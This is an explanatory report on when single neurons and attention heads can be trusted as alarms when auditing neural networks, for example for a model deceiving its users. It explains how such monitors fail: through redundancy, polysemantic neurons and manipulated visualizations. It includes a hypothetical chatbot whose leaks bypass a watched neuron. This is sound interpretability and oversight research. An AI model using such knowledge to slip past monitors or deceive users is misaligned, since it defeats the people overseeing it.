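# When single neurons and attention heads can be trusted in auditing neural networks

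## Neurons, attention heads and the claims auditors make about them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many multiplications and additions. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, automatically, so the people who build a network know how it learned but not much about what it learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what it learned by examining its calculations.

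Suppose an auditor worries that a model will deceive its users, and finds one small component that becomes active whenever the model does so in tests. The auditor could monitor that component and raise an alarm when its activity passes a threshold. Recording this one number takes little compute. Whether the alarm can be trusted depends on what the component responds to and on what the rest of the network can do without it.

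This report is about single neurons and single attention heads. Both are units, meaning parts that are defined by the network's design before anyone tries to interpret them.

### What a neuron and an attention head compute

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vector starts out as an entry in a lookup table, and every layer then adds something to it. This is the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define as a running sum of the outputs of all components so far. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and both read from the stream and add their result back to it:

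stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The model uses the final sum to compute a score for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, setting aside some rescaling steps, the scores split into a contribution from each head and each MLP block, because the model adds their outputs to form the final sum. It therefore makes sense to ask what one part contributes.

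Attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each attention block, move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token gets, and the weights sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights and writes a transformed version of the average into the current token's stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the head reads from, while the values and the final transformation determine what it writes. Induction heads, a much-studied example, help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Because a head's output is a vector, an auditor who wants to set a threshold on a head first has to pick one number to measure, such as the weight it gives to a particular earlier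 token.

The MLP block works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the numbers that come out of the nonlinear function, which is the usual meaning in transformers.

Take a toy stream of three numbers, (2, −1, 3), and a neuron with input weights (0.5, 1, 1) and a constant offset of −1. Its weighted sum is

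2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 1 + 3 × 1 − 1 = 2

ReLU, a common nonlinear function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron's activation is 2. If its output weights are (0, 1.5, −0.5), it adds 2 × (0, 1.5, −0.5) = (0, 3, −1) to the stream, which becomes (2, 2, 2). If the third number in the stream had been 0 instead of 3, the sum would have been −1 and the activation 0, so the neuron would have added nothing.

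Many recent models, including Llama 3, use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which is first passed through a nonlinear function. This product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. An auditor who looked only at large positive values would miss the negative feature.

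### Units that carry several things, and things that span several units

InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Zoom In* that these have no subtle feature in common, because the images they optimized to excite the neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bonnets. A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic. An auditor who used this neuron to detect cats would also flag cars.

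Superposition is the leading explanation, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A direction is a particular mixture of neurons, and a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example in the same classifier, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly detect dogs. The overlap does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. For language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, and polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own. If the hypothesis is right, an alarm is less reliable because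 the watched neuron fires for unrelated reasons and some of the feature the auditor cares about is in neurons that nobody is watching.

Auditors can look beyond single neurons with sparse autoencoders and linear probes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct the audited model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called an SAE latent. Latents are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they are not part of the audited model, and the reconstruction always loses some information. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of many activations, with weights that the auditor fits to labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

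Researchers intervene on a model to find out what it uses. One such intervention, ablation, removes a unit's contribution by setting its activity to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. The choice matters because the unit's activity may rarely be zero, in which case setting it to zero may do damage more by putting the model in an unusual state than by removing the unit's contribution.

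### Scoring a unit as a detector

An alarm turns a unit's activity into a yes or a no, and two rates describe how well it does so. Recall is the share of real cases that the alarm catches. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Say a test set holds 200 deceptive answers and 10,000 honest ones, and the alarm flags 180 of the deceptive answers and 100 of the honest ones. Its recall is 90% and its false alarm rate is 1%. (More than a third of its 280 flags are still wrong, because honest answers are so much more common.)

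Lowering the threshold raises both rates. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random real case scores higher than a random harmless one. If two real cases score 5 and 3 and two harmless cases score 4 and 1, the real case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

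An auditor can be wrong about what a unit does even when its AUROC is high. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well single neurons pick out 1,500 particular two-word phrases and found a mean AUROC of 0.988. But the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained its phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for features from a transcoder, a learned and sparser stand-in for an MLP block. The neurons separated text with the phrase from the comparison text, but they responded most strongly to something else.

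### Detection, causation and localization

Auditors make three kinds of claim about a unit, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A detection claim is that the unit's activity predicts some property or behaviour. A causal claim is that changing the unit changes the behaviour. A localization claim is that only this unit carries the function.

Suppose a bank's chatbot sometimes reveals a customer's account number. An auditor collects 100 conversations in which it does so and 1,000 in which it does not, all in English. Neuron A is active in every leak and inactive in all the other conversations, so the detection claim holds on this test set with an AUROC of 1. When the auditor sets A to zero, the leaks stop, and when the auditor forces A to a high value in a harmless conversation, the chatbot leaks an account number, so the causal claim holds too. The auditor might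 naturally conclude that neuron A is where the model decides to leak.

Suppose that two neurons, A and B, push the chatbot towards leaking, and that it leaks whenever their combined push reaches 3. In the English conversations, A and B each contribute 2. Removing A lowers the total to 2 and prevents the leak, as the auditor saw. Removing B would have done the same, but the auditor never tried it. When a customer writes in Spanish, A contributes nothing and B contributes 4, so the chatbot leaks without triggering the alarm on A.

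Every measurement in the audit was correct, but the 100% recall applied to leaks of the kind in the test set. It would carry over to other leaks only if those also had to go through A. Detection on a test set is therefore not enough for an alarm, because if other units can carry the function, the behaviour can occur while the watched unit stays inactive. Strictly speaking, an alarm does not need the localization claim to be true, since watching A would be enough if A and B always rose together. It does not need the causal claim either, since a symptom can be a good warning for as long as it accompanies the disease. But then the auditor needs some other reason to think that the watched unit's activity will keep accompanying the behaviour on untested inputs, and a test set alone does not provide one.

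Real models do distribute functions in this way. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons, in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that make the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They measured the effect of ablation by KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities don't change and grows as they shift, and counted 0.7 or more as a real disruption. Over 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. They also kept the six, plus four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts of every kind, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers. The median was then only 0.053.

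Yet removing any one of the six did almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". An auditor who found and ablated just one of these neurons would probably have wrongly concluded that it had nothing to do with the behaviour. In the chatbot the error was the opposite, because ablating A made A look solely responsible. The six neurons are also not the whole mechanism, since the attention heads and all the other layers were still running. The same search, run on ten million new prompts, found groups of up to 128 neurons that could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of them. Some of the remainder may reflect the limits of the search, but if small groups explain that little so far, we should not expect single neurons to explain more.

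### An old dispute

Doubts about single units predate modern networks by decades. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted a local scheme, which uses one unit for each thing represented, with a distributed one, in which each thing is a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. They preferred the distributed scheme because overlapping patterns let a network apply what it learns about one thing to similar things. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will then predict the same of gorillas, whereas changing a single chimpanzee unit in a local scheme leaves the gorilla unit unchanged. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky took the distributed side in a chapter of Rumelhart's collection *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). Smolensky (1988) marked the opposing idea, that individual units mean roughly what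 words mean, "to be rejected", on the grounds that a network of such units might model simple word associations but could not handle a task like answering questions. These arguments were about how to model human thought, and nobody yet had a large trained network whose units they could examine.

In 2020 the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, proposed taking seriously the hope that each neuron means something. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one at a time. After thousands of hours of study, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron is understandable, with curve detectors as a leading example, though they acknowledged that the field was divided. Their position was less extreme than it can sound, because they defined features as directions, with the single neuron as a convenient special case, and they themselves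 publicized the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Leavitt and Morcos complained in a 2020 critique, summarized in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), that intuition was driving this research more than testable hypotheses were.

For some years after that, most work on language models set neurons aside in favour of SAE latents. Results from 2026 have partly restored confidence in neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of a model's preference for the right verb form ("the parents are", "the parent is"), which is as compact as the best account using SAE latents. They argue that neurons got a bad reputation partly because researchers read the MLP block in the wrong place, after the second matrix, where the same analysis needs roughly a hundred times as many components. Shabalin and Piotrowski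 found that in the later layers of several models, over half of all transcoder activity comes from features that each closely match one existing neuron. They also tested how closely the examples that activate a unit fit a single topic. Neurons did about as well as the learned features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse over the full range. An alarm with a low threshold on a neuron will therefore respond to a more mixed set of causes than the neuron's strongest examples suggest.

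## Choosing which units to inspect

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or nearly 459,000 in total, plus its attention heads and the thousands of coordinates of its residual stream. An auditor cannot study all of these by hand and has to start from a shortlist. The auditor can exclude some coordinates before looking at any data, because the mathematics of the transformer gives no reason to expect them to be individually meaningful.

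### Why some coordinates are arbitrary

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, a feature adds the vector (5, 0) to it, and a neuron has input weights (2, 1). The neuron's weighted sum is 5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 10. Now rotate both vectors by the same angle, about 53 degrees. The feature becomes (3, 4), the weights become (0.4, 2.2), and the sum is 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 2.2 = 10. The feature is now spread across both coordinates instead of one, but the neuron receives the same input.

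This works for a whole transformer. Let R be a rotation matrix and Rᵀ its transpose, which undoes the rotation. Multiply everything that any component writes to the stream by R, so that the stream s becomes Rs. Then replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ. Each reader now receives

(WRᵀ)(Rs) = Ws

which is what it received before, so the model's predictions do not change. (Layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each block reads it, is a small exception that comes up below.) If an auditor finds something meaningful in coordinate 700 of the stream, there is another model that computes exactly the same function and has that thing smeared over every coordinate.

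MLP neurons are different because of the nonlinearity. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of 5 and −5. ReLU turns these into (5, 0). If we apply the same rotation to the sums first, they become (7, 1). Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (5, −5) instead of (5, 0). The rotation has cancelled the effect of the nonlinearity, and in general no adjustment to the surrounding weights can restore it.

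*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that the architecture singles out. The paper usually reserves the word "neuron" for an axis of such a basis, because it only makes sense to ask whether a single coordinate is interpretable when the basis is privileged. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes, but they may not.

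An attention head is a sensible unit to inspect because each head computes its own attention weights, so mixing the values of two heads would change the result. Within a head, though, the entries of the value vector are as arbitrary as the residual stream's coordinates, because the head's output matrix could undo any rotation of them. An auditor should therefore inspect the head as a whole rather than individual entries of its value vector.

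### Why the residual stream has special axes anyway

If no axis of the stream is special, a feature should point in an effectively random direction. The squares of a unit vector's *d* coordinates sum to 1, so the average square is 1/*d* and a typical coordinate is about 1/√*d* in size. With 1,280 coordinates, that is about 0.028, so a feature with a strength of 10 would add only about 0.28 to a typical coordinate.

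Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers certain coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced this in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and found 20 to 60 outliers in a typical layer. A feature in a random direction would need a strength of about 215 to bring a typical coordinate to 6, and it would then enlarge most of the coordinates rather than a few dozen.

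Because the cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which needs no cut-off. It is the average fourth power of the numbers' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Fourth powers grow so fast that a few extreme values can dominate the result. For example, if 49 of 100 numbers are 1, 49 are −1, one is 10 and one is −10, the mean is 0, the variance is 2.98 and the average fourth power is 200.98. The kurtosis is then 200.98 / 2.98², or about 22.6. Without the two extreme numbers it would be 1.

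If no basis is privileged, the coordinates of the stream at one token should have a kurtosis of about 3. One way to pick a random direction is to draw each coordinate from the same Gaussian distribution and rescale the result. The stream is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, so its coordinates should also be Gaussian, which gives a kurtosis of 3. The real stream had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. When the researchers randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, which confirmed that the original axes were special. A high kurtosis is stronger evidence for a privileged basis than a kurtosis of 3 is against one, because a privileged basis can also produce a kurtosis of 3 if the features' strengths are Gaussian.

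Layer normalization does not seem to be what makes these axes special. It was a plausible cause because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model with a version that does neither, and it performed just as well. Its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the weights of a trained model. Its loss was 3.02, and the rotation changed it only slightly, by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting points.

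Rounding might still matter during training, so they also trained two models with built-in rotations. One applied the same fixed rotation between the stream and every layer, and the other used a separate rotation for every read from the stream and every write to it. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, so transformers do not seem to need special axes, and in both the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the model with one shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their own calculations. They almost vanished in the model with separate rotations, so the outliers seem to arise when many layers work in the same coordinates.

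This left Adam as the most likely cause. Adam is an optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights during training, and it scales the update to each weight according to how large that weight's gradients have recently been. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimizer, moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. If the gradient is (5, 0), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 0). The 53-degree rotation turns that gradient into (3, 4) and would turn the step into (0.6, 0.8), but Adam evens out the two sizes and moves in the direction (1, 1) instead. The choice of axes therefore affects what the model learns with Adam but not with SGD.

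Elhage, Lasenby and Olah said that they had not conclusively proved Adam responsible. Two researchers later trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam, as *S2D* (2026) reports in its review of the evidence, but was about zero with SGD. SGD needed some 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but the extra steps probably don't explain the difference. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found more outliers with Adam even in an image classifier that both optimizers trained equally fast. Normalization layers raised the kurtosis in that classifier under either optimizer, so Adam may not be the only influence. Perhaps the most direct evidence comes from *From Attention to Activation* (2024), which almost eliminated the outliers with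 a version of Adam that computes its running averages in rotated coordinates.

So the stream has privileged axes, but an axis can be privileged without being meaningful. *From Attention to Activation* notes that the outlier coordinates appear to be the same for any input text, and suggests that they are by-products of the optimizer that represent nothing in the text. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) gives more reason to think they could have a function. In LLaMA-2, for example, coordinate 1512 stands out in the attention blocks' output weights in all 32 layers, so it might be a channel through which layers communicate. An auditor doesn't need to settle this, because a coordinate that is large on nearly every input is a poor detector either way.

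### Neurons against random directions

Even where the architecture favours the axes, whether features line up with them has to be tested. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that features do not. They collected the images that most strongly activated single units in a classifier of handwritten digits, and found that each set had something in common, such as a rounded lower stroke. They then did the same for random mixtures of units, and those sets looked just as coherent. They saw the same pattern in AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. They concluded that meaning belongs to the layer's whole space of activations and not to individual units. However, they judged the sets by eye and looked only at the images that produced the strongest activations.

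In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) devised a stricter test. They assembled images in which every pixel was labelled with the concepts it belonged to, such as colours, textures and objects, using 1,197 concepts in all. For each unit, they marked the areas where its activity was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the areas labelled with each concept. They scored the overlap by intersection over union, which is the area in both divided by the area in at least one. If 100 pixels are marked for a unit, 80 are labelled as lamp, and 30 are both, the score is 30/150 = 0.2.

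Researchers counted how many different concepts had a matching unit (one scoring above 0.04) among the 256 units of a late layer of AlexNet, then rotated the layer's activations at random and counted again. The count fell by 80%, and by less for smaller rotations. It should have stayed about the same if interpretable directions were everywhere. The rotation destroyed no information, because the next layer could undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues checked this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) by retraining the upper layers of a similar network on rotated activations. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

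The same work suggests that the 2013 result was misleading because it relied on top images. For some visual concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random mixture of units looked highly consistent, but the mixture matched the concept less well over the whole dataset than the best single unit did. I would therefore give more weight to the 2017 finding that neurons are a better place to look than random directions, at least for image classifiers of that period.

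Units that score just 0.04 can still be poor detectors. Two areas of equal size get that score when they share only about 8% of their pixels, so a unit could count as a lamp detector while missing most of the lamps. The training method also matters. Batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's activity during training, slightly raised AlexNet's accuracy but made its units considerably less interpretable. When Zhou and colleagues widened the layer from 256 units to 768, many more concepts had a matching unit, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 made little further difference.

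### When a feature gets a neuron to itself

More neurons should help if features share neurons for lack of space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to analyse in detail. The simplest one squeezes *n* features into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then reconstructs them. Each feature *i* has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how much an error in it counts, and a sparsity S, which is the probability that it is absent. Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores it. In a purely linear network, the loss behaves like

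Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum, the feature benefit, gets smaller as the network stores more features at full length. The right-hand sum, the interference, gets larger when directions overlap, because each feature then disturbs the reconstruction of others. Suppose there are two features and one number to store them in. Storing only feature 1 gives a loss of I₂. Storing both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1, reduces the left-hand sum to zero but raises the right-hand sum to I₁ + I₂, so the total loss is higher. A linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

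Adding a ReLU to the output changes this. If only feature 1 is present, the stored number is 1, and the network outputs 1 for feature 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0 for feature 2, which is correct. It is equally correct if only feature 2 is present. Only when both are present do they cancel out, and then the network loses both. Say that each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability *p* = 1 − S. Leaving out feature 2 costs I₂*p* on average, while storing both costs (I₁ + I₂)*p*². Sharing is therefore better than leaving out feature 2 when

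*p* < I₂ / (I₁ + I₂)

If the features are equally important, this holds when each is present less than half the time. If feature 2 is only a ninth as important as feature 1, *p* has to be below 10%. A trained network can also adjust constant offsets, which moves the cut-off somewhat. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks and found abrupt switches between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension, depending on sparsity and relative importance.

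This network has no privileged basis, since one can rotate its stored numbers freely. To give it neurons, the researchers applied a ReLU to the stored numbers as well. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, and trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity. The best ones stored the features as follows:

| How often each feature is present | Features stored | Neurons with a single feature |
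|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 |
| 20–50% | 6 | 3 |
| 15% | 7 | 2 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 |
| 5–8% | 8 | 0 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 |

When features are present 20–50% of the time, the three most important each have their own neuron and the next three share two. When features are rarest, each corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons make ten pairs, one for each feature, and each neuron belongs to four pairs, so it responds to four features.

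This task doesn't require the neurons' ReLU, so the researchers also trained networks on one that does, computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features without sharing. When features were present 30% of the time, every neuron still represented a single feature. When they were present 0.1% of the time, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At frequencies in between, the same network had both kinds of neuron, and the single-feature neurons tended to represent the most important features. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations came from the main feature and their weaker ones from a mix of features. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw a similar pattern in language models.

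If large models work like this, dedicated neurons are most likely for features that are common in the training data and useful for predicting it, such as quotation marks or plural nouns. Deception of the model's own users is probably much rarer in that data and less important to the training loss, so it is less likely to have a dedicated neuron. This is only a rough guide. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks to real ones, and nobody can look up how sparse or important a real feature is.

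### Ranking neurons by their contribution

An auditor who has examples of a behaviour can also rank neurons by how much they contribute to it. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their measure *m* is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They compared each sentence with a version in which the noun was switched between singular and plural ("the parents", "the parent"). They estimated a neuron's contribution by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two sentences by the rate at which *m* changes with that activity.

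The highest-ranked neurons formed the circuit C, which was tested by ablation, meaning that neurons were set to their average activity. In the formulas below, *m* is the measure averaged over test sentences: *m*(M) for the intact model, *m*(∅) with every neuron ablated, *m*(C) with only the circuit left, and *m*(not C) with only the circuit ablated.

faithfulness = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(M) − *m*(∅))

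completeness = (*m*(not C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(M) − *m*(∅))

Suppose *m* is 5 for the intact model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit left and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Completeness matters because *m* stays high after the circuit is ablated if neurons outside it can do the same job, which is the redundancy that Shilov and colleagues found.

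Neurons had a hundredfold advantage over the MLP block's outputs in Llama, and two Gemma 2 models showed a similar gap. Arora and colleagues suggest the gap arises because the neurons have a privileged basis and the outputs do not. The outputs are in the residual stream's coordinates, so one active neuron changes thousands of them slightly, and a circuit has to include many of them to capture that neuron's effect.

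A method called RelP improved the ranking further. It replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same result on the given input, then estimates all the contributions in a single backward pass. With RelP, the circuit of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both faithfulness and completeness. RelP also did better than the older method when no matched pairs of sentences were available. This helps auditors, who will rarely have a matched harmless version of every bad answer.

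The figure of 200 counts a neuron twice if it matters at two positions in the sentence, so the number of distinct neurons may be even lower, out of nearly 459,000 in the model. But faithfulness and completeness are properties of the group. The scores could be the same whether three neurons supplied nearly all of the effect or all 200 contributed equally, in which case each would supply half a percent and an auditor who removed one would hardly notice. The agreement result therefore does not show that any one neuron is essential, although single neurons can matter a great deal in other tasks. Arora and colleagues, for example, could often change the model's answer from a state's capital to the state by adjusting just one neuron.

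An auditor cannot tell what a neuron does from its high rank alone. Neuron 12056 in layer 19, one of the top neurons for agreement, goes strongly negative on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to". Twelve other neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many positions, because they are always active. Arora and colleagues removed them by hand. An auditor can find such neurons by running the same ranking on unrelated text, and should drop them from the shortlist.

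Labels allow a more selective search. Using 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose contribution separates sums ending in a particular digit from all other sums. For each digit, they found a neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, which is as informative with the sign reversed. An auditor could look for neurons that separate honest from deceptive answers in the same way. But the best of several hundred thousand neurons will look good partly by luck, so its score on the data used for the search will be too high.

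### Training models to have readable units

All of this takes the model as given, but models can also be trained to be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This sparsity also makes the stream's own axes special, because rotating a mostly zero matrix would fill it with nonzero numbers.

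The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron in the earliest MLP layer is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. These parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of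 them. With so few connections, an auditor could realistically check what else the two neurons do.

Another circuit, in a sparse model, estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

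Even in sparse models, some neurons also respond to things outside the task, and in more complex tasks concepts are still spread over several neurons. The bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one on a narrow set of texts, such as texts about deception, using learned maps to translate between the two. An alarm on a unit in that sparse model would have the same weakness as an alarm on an SAE latent, because the unit would not be part of the model under audit.

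Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have a describable job. They set a weight to zero, collected the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered at most 25%. Over ten fresh samples of text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model had rules that passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. Pythia's pass rate had been 12% on the text used to write the rules.

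## Finding out what a neuron responds to: curve detectors

After shortlisting units, an auditor has to find out what each one responds to. The fullest example of doing this for single neurons is a study of ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes them as probably the best-characterized neurons in that network. The Circuits thread researchers published the study in two parts, in 2020 and 2021, and others have since studied the same neurons with newer tools.

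InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron, with the same weights, at every position on a grid covering the image. The neuron's activation at a position depends only on the patch of the image around it. Each neuron therefore produces a grid of activations per image, and figures for how often it fires refer to positions rather than images.

The ten curve detectors are in an early layer called mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The researchers chose them partly because curves fall between edges, which most people in the field accept that the first layers of such networks detect, and ears or faces, where many doubt claims about dedicated neurons. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the pixels that it is feasible to trace the whole calculation back to the image.

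### Four claims about a curve detector

It is fairly easy to show that a neuron's strong activations nearly always coincide with curves. The Circuits researchers set out to defend four claims that go further:

- Causality: the neuron responds to curves themselves, and not to something that tends to appear alongside them.
- Generality: it responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and over a wide range of radii.
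- Purity: it has no meaningful second function. Weak responses to edges and angles don't count against this, because they follow from the way the network detects curves.
- Family: the neurons together cover every orientation.

Causality here concerns what makes the neuron fire, whereas an auditor's causal claim concerns the neuron's effect on the model's behaviour.

Several of the experiments took a lot of manual work, so they used only one of the ten neurons, number 379 in the layer (written 3b:379).

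### Feature visualization

Feature visualization produces an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. Starting from random noise, it calculates how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the activation, adjusts all the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats these two steps many times. For the curve detectors, the result was always a curve.

This is evidence that curves cause 3b:379 to activate. The optimization adds only what raises the activation, as Olah and colleagues point out, and it produced curves. Photographs alone could suggest that the neuron detects clocks, since many of the ones that activate it most show clocks. The researchers also ran the optimization with an extra term that rewards variety among the images, and they still got only curves. If the neuron responded about equally to curves and to something else, the images should have shown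 both.

The images also contained unexpected short lines at right angles to the curve. The researchers called this "combing" and found it in curve detectors from other models too. It might reflect wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. The researchers did not favour any explanation, so part of what excites even this neuron remains unexplained.

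Knowing which input activates a neuron most strongly is little help in predicting its response to other inputs. Suppose neurons P and Q both range from 0 to 10 and both reach 10 on the same image of a curve. P gives at least 8 for every similar curve, while Q gives 0 for nearly everything except that one image. Their visualizations are identical. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. Someone who knows only a neuron's highest and lowest values, and the images that produce them, can guess the midpoint for any new image. For P and Q the midpoint is 5, so the guess is off by at most 5. The paper shows that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that real neurons behave like Q, but an auditor needs other evidence to rule this out.

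Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether InceptionV1 processes visualizations in the same way as photographs. They visualized units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class such as "cat". At every earlier layer, they compared the activations from a class's visualization with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only after that. The optimized "cat" image therefore activates the cat unit largely through different patterns of activation in earlier layers than photographs of cats do.

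This result may not apply to curve detectors, which have far fewer layers beneath them than the last-layer units do. Still, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. They add that someone with control over a model can make its visualizations show almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images, which matters if the auditor did not train the model. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that existing versions of the method often produce repetitive, unrecognizable images, and proposes a replacement that scales better to modern networks.

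### Photographs from the whole activation range

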